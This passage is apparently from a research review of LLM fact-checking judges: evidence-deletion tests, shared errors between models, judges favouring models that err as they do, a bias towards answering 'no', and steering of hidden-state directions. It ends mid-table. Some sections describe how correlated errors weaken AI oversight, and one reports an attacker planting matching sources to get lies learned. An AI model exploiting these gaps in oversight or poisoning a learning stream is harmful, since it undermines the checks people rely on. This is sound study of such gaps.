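The procedure is a loop:

1. The judge receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It answers SUPPORT, REFUTE or NOT ENOUGH INFO and lists the sentences it relied on.
2. The researchers delete those sentences and leave the rest.
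3. The judge checks the same claim against what is left, and again cites its evidence.
4. The researchers repeat the deletion until the judge has seen four reduced versions of the text.

They stopped at four because accuracy had levelled off by then. In later rounds, models often cited sentence numbers that didn't exist.

The full text either supports or refutes each claim in the test, so a judge that depends on the evidence should start with the right label and switch to NOT ENOUGH INFO once the evidence is removed. In the Queen example described earlier, Llama instead repeated SUPPORT and cited a different sentence.

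The three scores are calculated from a₀, the accuracy with the full text, and a₁ to a₄, the accuracies after each deletion. Accuracy still means agreement with the original label, so lower accuracy is better after a deletion.

- **Immediate sensitivity:** IS = 1 − a₁/a₀
- **End-state retention:** ER = 1 − a₄/a₀
- **Ideal offset:** IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

Deng and colleagues report all three as percentages, and higher is better. (The name "end-state retention" is confusing, because a high score means that the judge retained few of its verdicts.)

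For example, GPT-4o-mini was 87.24% accurate with the full text on FEVER, a large set of claims that people wrote for checking against Wikipedia. Its immediate sensitivity was 54.91, so after the first deletion it still gave the original label for 87.24 × (1 − 0.5491) ≈ 39% of the claims. Its end score was 78.21, so about 19% still had that label after four rounds. The ideal offset was 71.27, so accuracy averaged about 29% over the four rounds.

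The ideal offset should be interpreted with care because it uses raw accuracy, so a judge gets a better score for being wrong at the start. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly labelled only 48.62% of the claims in one dataset when it had the full text. It would have scored 51.38 on that dataset even if it had never changed a verdict.

### How many verdicts survive

The table shows accuracies converted back from the published scores. Each cell gives the percentage of claims that received the original label before any deletion, after one round of deletion and after four. SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, Climate-FEVER pairs climate claims with individual sentences from Wikipedia, and Check-COVID pairs claims about COVID-19 with scientific and medical sources.

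| Judge | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 → 39 → 19 | 83 → 31 → 1 | 65 → 16 → 2 | 89 → 30 → 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 → 20 → 1 | 77 → 18 → 2 | 49 → 13 → 2 | 80 → 23 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83 → 27 → 4 | 76 → 20 → 0 | 52 → 10 → 0 | 84 → 26 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 → 47 → 27 | 83 → 43 → 6 | 69 → 44 → 19 | 83 → 46 → 6 |

Nearly all the lost verdicts became NOT ENOUGH INFO. Judges rarely switched between SUPPORT and REFUTE; the highest rate was just under 3%, for Llama on SciFact.

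Deng and colleagues' results don't support, for most of the models they tested, their conclusion that off-the-shelf models "rely more on their parametric knowledge than on the evidence provided". GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen2.5-32B lost more than half of their correct verdicts on every dataset once the first cited sentences were removed. Only Llama kept a majority at that point, and after four rounds it had lost about two thirds of its correct verdicts on FEVER and more on the other datasets. By the end, GPT-4o-mini had lost 99.07% of its correct verdicts on SciFact, so memory can explain almost none of them.

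Still, a judge that repeats its verdict on 39% of claims after losing the sentences it cited has a problem of some kind.

### Is memory holding the verdict in place?

The remaining text may still support the claim. GPT-4o-mini cited only about 70% of the evidence sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked, so the first deletion left the rest in place. For about 5% of the claims, it gave the right label without citing any of the marked sentences, so all of them stayed in the text. The annotators had also looked only for enough evidence to settle each claim, not for every relevant sentence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether the model read the answer in the text or recalled it.

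The judge may have been using evidence that it hadn't cited the first time. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SciFact fell from 31% after one round of deletions to 1% after four. If memory alone had kept its verdicts the same, deleting more sentences should have made little difference.

However, the judge also has less text to cite in each round, and an almost empty document is easy to recognize as insufficient. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small fact-checking models to answer "not enough information" when a placeholder replaced the evidence. The models recognized every new case with a placeholder, but no cases where the text was closely related to the claim and still insufficient. The near-zero figures after four rounds are therefore weak evidence that the judge reads carefully. The first round is more informative because most of the document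 is still there.

Qiu and colleagues also had people check how often leftover text settles a claim. They built cases from SciFact by replacing a claim's evidence with other text, often from the same document. In one set of 122 cases, 3.3% were faulty, meaning that the text did support or refute the claim, or that the case was ambiguous or invalid. In a set of 250 that included closely matching text from elsewhere, 10.8% were faulty. Leftover evidence therefore seems uncommon once all the marked sentences are removed. It is probably more common in Deng and colleagues' test, where marked sentences remain if the judge doesn't cite them all.

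Another possibility is that the judge treats related text as proof. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model with unrelated passages as its examples of insufficient evidence, it correctly identified only 22% of 54 human-checked hard cases as insufficient and labeled 57% as supported. A model can make this mistake without using any prior knowledge of the claim.

Some verdicts may also stay the same because of the deletion procedure itself. If a judge cites no evidence for its verdict, or cites a sentence that doesn't exist, there is nothing to delete, so the next round repeats the same prompt and usually produces the same verdict. Deng and colleagues observed both failures but don't report how many of the unchanged verdicts resulted from them.

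Replacing all the evidence avoids most of these problems. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset based on the work of professional fact-checkers. In one condition, each claim came with its annotated evidence mixed with passages written for other claims on related topics. In the other, the judge saw only passages written for other claims.

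Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B reached 153 correct verdicts other than "not enough information" with the evidence present, and 27 with it replaced. The 27-billion-weight version went from 118 to 17. On Deng and colleagues' first score, these drops would score about 82 and 86, higher than any off-the-shelf model in their study. The comparison is rough because the models are newer and the claims are different, but it suggests that text left over from the original document explains part of the persistence.

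The smaller judge still gave a verdict on 43 claims and matched the reference label on 63% of them, while the larger judge gave a verdict on 21 and matched on 81%. The judges could have relied on memory or on passages that happened to be relevant to the claims.

A model can also simply misread the evidence. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages named a prank website called React 365. In a version of the system with several cooperating roles, the 9B model took this passage to mean that the claim came from a prank website and ruled it refuted. Both single judges abstained when given the same passages.

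Deng and colleagues support their conclusion with measurements of the models' internal activity, but the deletion results alone can't show that memory is the cause. One could test this behaviourally by asking the judge about every claim without a document, then checking whether its verdicts were more likely to stay the same after the deletion on the claims it got right.

Sun, Shang and colleagues sorted claims this way in their tests with altered evidence. GPT-4o-mini kept 40% of its confident, right verdicts but only 25% of its uncertain ones, and DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% and 44%. Firmer beliefs therefore seem to make some models more likely to keep their verdicts. But the difference was under one percentage point for Phi-4, and two models kept more of their uncertain verdicts than their confident ones (33% against 30% for Llama-3-8B, and 61% against 51% for Qwen3-32B).

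### Memory in a complete fact-checking system

In practice, a judge often receives documents that another model helped to find, and that model's knowledge can also affect the result. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) studied this in HerO, an open fact-checking system that came second in a 2024 competition.

HerO first has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim. It then searches for real documents similar to that article, writes questions about the sentences it finds, and reaches a verdict from the questions and answers. Bakke and Heggelund used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for every step, whereas the original system used a 70-billion-parameter model for some.

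The imaginary article often contains information that matches the real evidence. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, had Llama-3.1-8B write such articles for FEVER and AVeriTeC claims. For 73% of the FEVER claims and 54% of the AVeriTeC claims, the article contained at least one sentence that followed from the real evidence. The model's memory can therefore influence which documents the judge sees.

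Yoon and colleagues also found that search results improved consistently only for these claims. But they compared results for the other claims with those of ordinary search over the whole dataset, which isn't entirely fair because claims that a model knows little about may be harder to search for by any method.

Bakke and Heggelund first removed the search and asked Llama to judge 500 AVeriTeC claims from memory. It answered "not enough evidence" for 235 and gave another verdict on the remaining 265, about half, despite having no evidence. The full system answered "not enough evidence" only 12 times.

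The two sets of verdicts agreed on 31% of claims, compared with about 25% expected by chance given how often each method used each label. So the full system wasn't simply repeating the verdicts Llama would have produced from memory.

### Slanted searches

In their second experiment, Bakke and Heggelund asked Llama to write three versions of the imaginary article, one supporting the claim, one opposing it, and one balanced. They ran the rest of the system separately for each version.

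They report that about half of the retrieved documents were unique to each slant, which slightly overstates the difference they measured. Their measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of documents two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list, and its values ranged from 0.42 to 0.56. If the lists are equally long, these values mean that the slant changed about 28% to 41% of each list, which is still a substantial difference.

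The overall shares of the final verdicts changed little. With supportive articles, the share of "supported" verdicts rose by 4 percentage points and the share of "refuted" verdicts fell by 4. With the other two versions, no verdict's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

These are net changes, so if 20 claims went from "supported" to "refuted" and another 20 went the other way, the totals would stay the same. Bakke and Heggelund don't report how many individual verdicts changed, but some did. One claim they traced was that a company connected with the US politician Matt Gaetz had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud. The ordinary system answered "not enough evidence", the supportive version answered "conflicting evidence", and the other two correctly answered "refuted". They chose this example because the verdicts differed, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

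Llama also refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when asked to write in support of them, compared with 2 when asked to write against them. Bakke and Heggelund describe the refused claims as ones that the model believes to be false or that are potentially harmful. They didn't measure its beliefs separately, and with claims like "5G causes COVID-19" the refusals could come from caution as well as disbelief. Either way, the system can more easily search for evidence against such a claim than for it.

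### Robustness or indifference?

Bakke and Heggelund call the verdict step "remarkably robust". This would be reassuring if the searches found different documents with the same message, which the two suggest may have happened. In the Gaetz example, the top three pieces of evidence were the same in three of the four versions. But the verdicts would look equally stable if the judge relied little on the documents. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change the content of the evidence.

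Shah (2026) did this with the same size of Llama 3.1 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*. The evidence for each of 190 English claims was a fact-checking article from which GPT-4o-mini removed sentences that gave away the verdict. Nearly all the claims were false, and Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct answer.

Llama's accuracy was 80% with the intact articles and fell to 56% when Shah dropped the most relevant sentences at the milder of two settings. When Shah changed details in those sentences instead, accuracy fell to 22% at the milder setting and 17% at the stronger one. Llama's judgements therefore depend heavily on the content of its evidence, and the totals in HerO probably stayed stable largely because the documents agreed with each other. Almost all the claims in the test were false, so it doesn't show whether altered evidence would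 change Llama's judgements of true claims as easily.

Altering evidence did much more damage than deleting it, and the other experiments show a similar difference. Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its right verdicts on FEVER after the sentences it had cited were deleted. Llama-3-8B kept only 30% of its confident, right verdicts when Sun, Shang and colleagues gave it misleading evidence. The claims and prompts differ, but small Llama models seem more likely to guess or rely on memory when evidence is missing than to contradict the text they are given. A failed search may therefore be riskier than it looks, because the user still receives a verdict and may assume that the documents support it.

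### When reading the study makes the verdict worse

Evidence can also make a model's verdicts less accurate. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims that misrepresent real scientific studies. Each model was given the full study, selected passages from it, or no evidence. The table shows how often the models called the claims incorrect. The results with evidence are from the more detailed of two prompts.

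| Model | No evidence | Selected passages | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 69.1% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 48.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 77.0% | 73.4% |

All three judges did best without evidence. Claude accepted 13% of the false claims from memory and 39% after reading the full study. Each claim cites a real study but distorts it, so a judge that misses the distortion may take the study's text as support. This is the opposite of relying too much on memory, and in these cases judging from memory would have served the user better.

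Whether the models had any evidence mattered more than how much they had. GPT-5 did better with the full study than with selected passages, while the other two models did slightly worse. The prompt made a bigger difference for GPT-5, which caught only 32.5% of the false claims when it had the full study and a shorter prompt.

The no-evidence scores may make the models look better than they are. The claims and their expert reviews are public, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The no-evidence condition also used a different prompt, which could account for part of the difference. Every claim is also false, so a model that called everything incorrect would score 100%.

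## Tests without a document: does a judge accept falsehoods it believes?

In a test by Ghafoor and colleagues, models caught more false health claims when they relied on memory than when they were given the study. But memory helps only when it is correct, and a judge without a document has nothing to correct a false belief with.

A model asked the same question again mostly repeats its error. For three sets of yes/no questions, Song and colleagues took the questions that each model had got wrong in their earlier probe and asked them again in plain yes/no form. The four models scored between 8 and 34 out of 100, depending on the model and the set, and GPT-4o never scored above 18 on these sets. Across all seven of their question sets, relevant text raised GPT-4o's average score from 42 to 74 on questions it had got wrong.

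When there is no text to add, an alternative is to ask a different model. This helps less if the second model makes the same mistakes.

### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges each accept 20 of 100 false claims and reject 20 of 100 true ones, and a claim passes only if both accept it. In the middle column, the judges share 12 of their 20 errors on the false claims and 12 of their 20 errors on the true ones.

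| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that pass both judges | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| True claims that at least one judge rejects | 36 | 28 | 20 |

If the two judges' errors are independent, the second judge rejects 16 of the 20 false claims that the first accepted. It rejects 8 if they share some errors and none if they share them all. Adding the second judge also means that more true claims are rejected, especially when the errors are independent. Both judges are 80% accurate in every column, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much a second judge helps.

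The first row also applies to a writer and a judge. If a model writes 20 false claims because it believes them, a judge with independent errors accepts 4 of them, but the same model accepts all 20 when it judges its own claims.

Researchers measure shared errors with the same correction for chance as in Cohen's kappa. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

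cₑ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

and the similarity of their errors is (cₒ − cₑ) / (1 − cₑ), where cₒ is the observed rate. For the two judges above, cₑ is 0.68, and the similarity is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three columns.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* contains part of the data, with results for 71 models on 13,868 four-option multiple-choice questions. On such questions, two models that chose wrong options at random would agree only a third of the time.

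The 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together, so it can't be used in the table above. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that gave the right answer would all be marked wrong for it. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers.

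Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Faulty answer keys might explain part of it, because they account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

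Panels of judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on natural language inference and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Its accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The models were comparing sentences instead of recalling facts, so they evidently share mistakes in reading as well as false beliefs.

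*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by a specialized judging model on a set of health questions. Three general-purpose models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The median of the three models' scores was never more accurate than the best single judge in any of the paper's tests. That comparison slightly favours the single judge, because the researchers picked that judge using the same data.

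### Judges give higher scores to models that err as they do

Goel and colleagues also tested whether shared errors affect grading. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, once with answer options and once without. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers correct or wrong without a reference answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its errors were to each judge's. Their similarity measure refines the formula above by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to each option.

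Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain. The effect tended to be smaller for larger judges.

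In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% against 41%. The judge also accepted many wrong answers from both models, unless they did much better without answer options than with them.

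Goel and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational. To show that shared errors cause the higher scores, they would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do well. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how good the free-text answers were, so controlling for it may not have removed the full effect of accuracy. All nine judges were open models from 2024.

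### Grading questions the judge can't answer

A more direct approach is to check whether the judge can answer the question itself. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, along with full reference answers. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

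Five of the six models then acted as judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human graders (Cohen's kappa) when it marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | Judge answered correctly: no reference | Judge answered correctly: human reference | Judge answered wrongly: no reference | Judge answered wrongly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
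| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on questions it had answered wrongly, and most were close to chance. The same judges graded the same answers fairly well once they had a correct reference (last column), which suggests that they didn't do worse mainly because those questions are harder to grade. Qwen2.5-7B with a reference even did better than GPT-4o without one.

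The human graders also had the reference for the finance questions, so a judge given the same reference would agree with them even if the reference was wrong. This probably explains little of the improvement, since the professionals wrote and checked these references carefully.

But a wrong answer doesn't show that the judge holds a false belief. The researchers took one answer per question from each model, and many of the finance questions require calculations, so some of the errors were probably slips. These results show that a judge needs to be able to solve a problem to grade it without help, which is a broader limitation than bias from stored falsehoods.

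Giving a judge its own answer as the reference is closer to a test of belief, because it commits the judge to a particular mistake. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, its kappa on questions it had got wrong was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with a human reference. But when marking single answers, Llama and Qwen did slightly better with their own wrong answers as references than with no reference.

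A reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own correct answers, a difference small enough to be chance. The average fell to 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. Model-written references still need checking. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references supplied with their MT-Bench questions were incorrect or had faulty reasoning.

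*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar benefit on 500 pairs of answers. A judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was 64.5% with no help, 85.2% with relevant background knowledge and 91.9% with a reference answer. The last figure is high partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. References may also make judgements worse when many different answers are acceptable. In a test on 310 summaries, a judge with a reference summary flagged more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

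### Shared beliefs or familiar style?

A judge might favour a similar model because it shares that model's false beliefs or because it is biased towards that model's writing style. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links judges' preference for their own text to the text's familiarity, not just to the model family that produced it. The two causes need different remedies, because rewording an answer would remove a bias towards style but not a bias caused by a shared false belief.

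Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between models from their multiple-choice answers, which have no style, so similar prose can't have inflated the measure. But models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, and the judges saw the models' prose, so style may still have affected their judgements.

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, especially when they had no reference answer or only one they had written themselves. A human-written reference narrowed the difference, even though the style of the answers stayed the same. This fits better with judges repeating their own errors than with judges favouring their own style, although a clear reference might also make style less influential.

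The clearest evidence that a judge's beliefs affect its ratings is still Zahraei and colleagues' experiment with the fictional Dr. Anvik, in which training changed a model's ratings of the same sentences. But the experiment doesn't show how much of judges' preference for answers from similar models comes from belief. Researchers could measure this by having a third model rewrite every answer in a uniform style, checking that the facts were unchanged, and seeing how much of the preference remained.

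### Saying "no" when it doesn't know

A judge often has no belief about a claim. To see what models do in this case, Song and colleagues asked each model yes/no versions of the questions they had sorted by what it knew. For each group of questions, they calculated accuracy on those whose right answer was "no" minus accuracy on those whose right answer was "yes". If we treat each question as a claim, this equals the false-rejection rate minus the false-acceptance rate.

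The table gives the average difference in percentage points across seven question sets. A positive number means the model wrongly answered "no" more often than it wrongly answered "yes".

| Model | Knows the answer | Believes a wrong answer | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, but has a relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9 | 30.8 | 63.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5 | 56.4 | 83.0 | 41.1 |
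| Mistral-7B | −15.0 | −6.1 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 6.6 | 27.1 | 15.0 |

All four models were most biased towards "no" on questions they couldn't answer. GPT-4o showed almost no bias on questions it could answer. Providing a relevant text reduced the bias in every model except Mistral, which had very little to begin with. Model size doesn't seem to determine the strength of the bias, since GPT-4o was more biased than the much smaller Mistral.

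The word "no" is part of the cause. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with two full statements, GPT-4o's difference on questions it couldn't answer went from 27.1 to −15.6. They defined a negative bias score as half the difference between the two formats:

NBS = ½(Δ for yes/no questions − Δ for two statements),

where Δ is the difference in accuracy described above. For questions the model couldn't answer, the score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. Step-by-step reasoning usually raised it. In one case, GPT-4o correctly identified the author of a novel as Matt Cohen and at first answered "yes" when asked whether the author had attended the University of Toronto. When told to reason, it noted that it knew of no widely available information about this and answered "no". A lack of evidence had become evidence against the claim.

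The middle column isn't quite a test of whether the model accepts falsehoods it believes. For four of the seven sets, the researchers made sure that the false answer in the question differed from the model's own wrong answer, so the model usually had no reason to accept it.

### Screening a stream of claims

In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) studied judges that decide which claims another model may learn from. With a simulated judge, the other model learned nearly every lie the judge approved and very few others.

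The stream of claims mixed facts about 120 invented people, lies about those people, and lies about real facts. It also contained "updates", which were real facts with a changed value that counted as true in the experiment. Some claims came with a sentence from a trusted source. Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion) each judged about 3,300 claims.

| Claim | Accepted by Phi-4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
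|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| New fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| New fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Update with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Update without a source | 4% | 1% |

The judges accepted very few lies, but they also rejected every true new fact that came without a source. Their verdicts on unsourced claims about invented people therefore carried almost no information, and a judge that always answered "False" would have done just as well.

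Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly in an earlier part of the study. In each run it approved about 2 of roughly 170 lies and rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true claims. The true claims it rejected were almost exactly the ones without a source.

The prompt encouraged this by telling the judge to be a "strict fact-checker" and allowing only "True" or "False", so a judge with no knowledge of a person still had to choose one. Rejecting the claim was arguably the right response. The study also doesn't test falsehoods that the judges believe, because the researchers built the lies from facts that the learning model already knew, and the judges probably knew most of those facts too. The 4–6% rate therefore applies to lies that a judge has good reason to reject, and the rate could be far higher for shared misconceptions.

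### Which error is larger?

For short claims with no document, wrongly rejecting true claims seems to be a bigger problem than accepting false ones. Lu and Setiawan's results for Qwen3-14B on real-world claims, described earlier, are consistent with this. The model rejected 58% of the true claims, and its overall accuracy implies that it accepted only about 15% of the false ones. It rejected even more true claims with the names masked, as one would expect if a model tends to answer "no" when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

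Error rates like these can make a judge's rejections nearly useless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true. A judge that rejects 58% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones would reject 522 true claims and 85 false ones, so only about one rejection in seven is correct.

Judges seem to make the opposite error with whole answers, which they rate too generously. Qwen2.5-72B was much too generous in Goel and colleagues' example. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that, without a reference, their ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most responses look good in isolation. A fluent answer with an explanation probably gives a judge more reasons to say "yes" than a bare sentence about a stranger.

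Neither pattern shows how often judges accept falsehoods they believe, because such falsehoods are a small part of most test sets. Even tests on misinformation may contain few of them. A model that accepted a false health claim from memory in Ghafoor and colleagues' test may have been guessing rather than stating a belief. To make a test of common misconceptions informative, researchers would need to ask each judge open questions first and keep only the misconceptions it repeats in its answers. Otherwise, a judge could score well because its developers had trained it to reject the best-known myths.

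### Outdated beliefs

An outdated belief can cause both errors at once. A judge that finished training before an election may reject the name of the new office holder and accept the name of the old one. A second judge trained in the same period is likely to share this mistake, even if its design is very different, so a more recently trained model would be a better choice.

The updates in Metales and Grabenheinrich's stream simulate this situation. Without a source, the judges accepted 4% and 1% of them, about the same rates as for lies about known facts. This is unsurprising because both kinds of claim contradict what the judge believes, and the judge cannot tell them apart.

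The researchers found the same limit when they used a model's beliefs to flag suspicious claims. They measured how much lower a probability the learning model assigned to a claim than to its own answer. This gap reflects whether a claim contradicts the model's beliefs, not whether it is false. In one test, a lie about a known fact had a larger gap than a true fact about an invented person 83% of the time. It had a larger gap than a true update only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

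The prompt stated that any source given was correct, so the judges should have accepted claims that came with one. Phi-4 accepted 99% of sourced facts about invented people but only 30% of sourced updates. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.2, which accepted 65% and 40% respectively. This is fairly strong evidence that belief causes false rejections, because the prompt was the same for both kinds of claim and the main difference was the judge's prior knowledge.

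The rate for real news could be much lower. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, judges given a reference answer rarely rejected an answer just because it was newer than their training. Metales and Grabenheinrich made their updates by randomly changing facts from an existing data set, which includes facts that hardly ever change, such as a person's native language. They also asked in their prompt whether the claim was true, not whether it matched the source.

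Because the judges rejected many updates, the system was allowed to learn a claim without the judge's approval if the claim contradicted the learning model's beliefs but a trusted source stated the same thing. The share of updates learned rose from 19% to 47% with Phi-4 as the judge, and from 23% to 46% with Llama 3.2. The safety of this method depends on the sources. In a test with a simulated judge, an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, and the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose to 65, compared with 41 when the judge alone decided.

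## Evidence from inside the model

So far, the evidence that a model's beliefs affect its verdicts comes from the verdicts themselves, as in the reference swaps by Lee and colleagues. Researchers can also look at the numbers a model calculates while producing a verdict, and change them to see whether the verdict changes.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which researchers call the token's hidden state. A hidden state can be treated as a point in space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, moving the hidden state in one direction may make the model more likely to answer "true", while moving it in the opposite direction makes "false" more likely. Steering means adding such a direction to the hidden state while the model runs, to change what the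 model does.

### Validity and plausibility

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used steering to study why models tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions. The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms and asked ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, whether each conclusion followed from its premises. One valid syllogism with a false conclusion was "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Some dogs are cats."

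The table shows how often two of the models were right when they answered immediately, without written reasoning.

| Model | Valid, true conclusion | Valid, false conclusion | Invalid, true conclusion | Invalid, false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | 60.9% | 67.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.3% | 60.9% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

The researchers' bias score is very similar to the two gaps defined earlier in this report. It averages the accuracy lost on valid arguments when the conclusion is false and on invalid arguments when the conclusion is true. These losses are 39.1 and 30.5 points for Qwen2.5-32B, so its bias is 34.8 points. Qwen3-14B's bias is 21.3 points, nearly all of it from rejecting valid arguments.

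To find a direction for validity, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They averaged it over the arguments the model called valid, and subtracted the average over the arguments it called invalid:

v(validity) = μ(valid) − μ(invalid),

where μ is the average hidden state at a given layer. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from single statements that the model called true or false. Using the model's own answers instead of the correct ones meant that the directions captured what the model took to be valid or true.

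Each direction worked well on its own task. Adding the validity direction in the later layers when the model had answered "invalid", or subtracting it when the model had answered "valid", reversed nearly every verdict. The same changes had almost no effect in the early layers.

### How closely the two directions align

The usual measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between two directions a and b:

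cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

For the two models in the table, the average cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was between about 0.5 and 0.6. As a control, the researchers also found directions for two other yes/no-style judgements: whether a request was harmless and whether one term was more general than another. The cosines between these directions and the validity direction were only between −0.17 and 0.13.

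Some of the alignment might come from the answer words. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and people often use them interchangeably. They do this less with "valid" and "harmless". The controls show that the alignment doesn't appear in every two-way choice, but they don't fully rule out this explanation.

Alignment also predicted the size of the bias, which counts against a purely verbal explanation. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, allowing for differences between models and for whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the cosine was 0.1 higher, the bias was about 5.6 points larger (p = 0.017). The strength of the relationship is very uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 1 to 10 points and the 57 combinations come from only ten models in three families.

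Alignment can't be the only cause, either. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 34.8 to 9.6 points, and generally reduced bias in the other models too, but it didn't significantly change the alignment. The researchers did not determine why reasoning helps.

### Using one direction to change the other judgement

The researchers next tested whether these directions causally affect a model's judgements. They added or subtracted the plausibility direction while a model judged validity, always to oppose its original verdict. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than 75% of verdicts at one or more layers, and the validity direction had a similar effect on judgements of truth. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where about half of the judgements changed.

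This shows that the alignment affects models' answers. However, it is less independent of the cosine result than it looks, because adding one direction also moves the hidden state along the other. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.6 and similar lengths, adding the first moves the hidden state 60% as far along the second as adding the second itself would. Changing a verdict by steering also doesn't show that the model normally reaches its verdicts the same way.

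Finally, the researchers tried to separate the two judgements. They averaged the hidden states over the whole validity task, subtracted the average over the whole plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden states at one layer while the model judged validity.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
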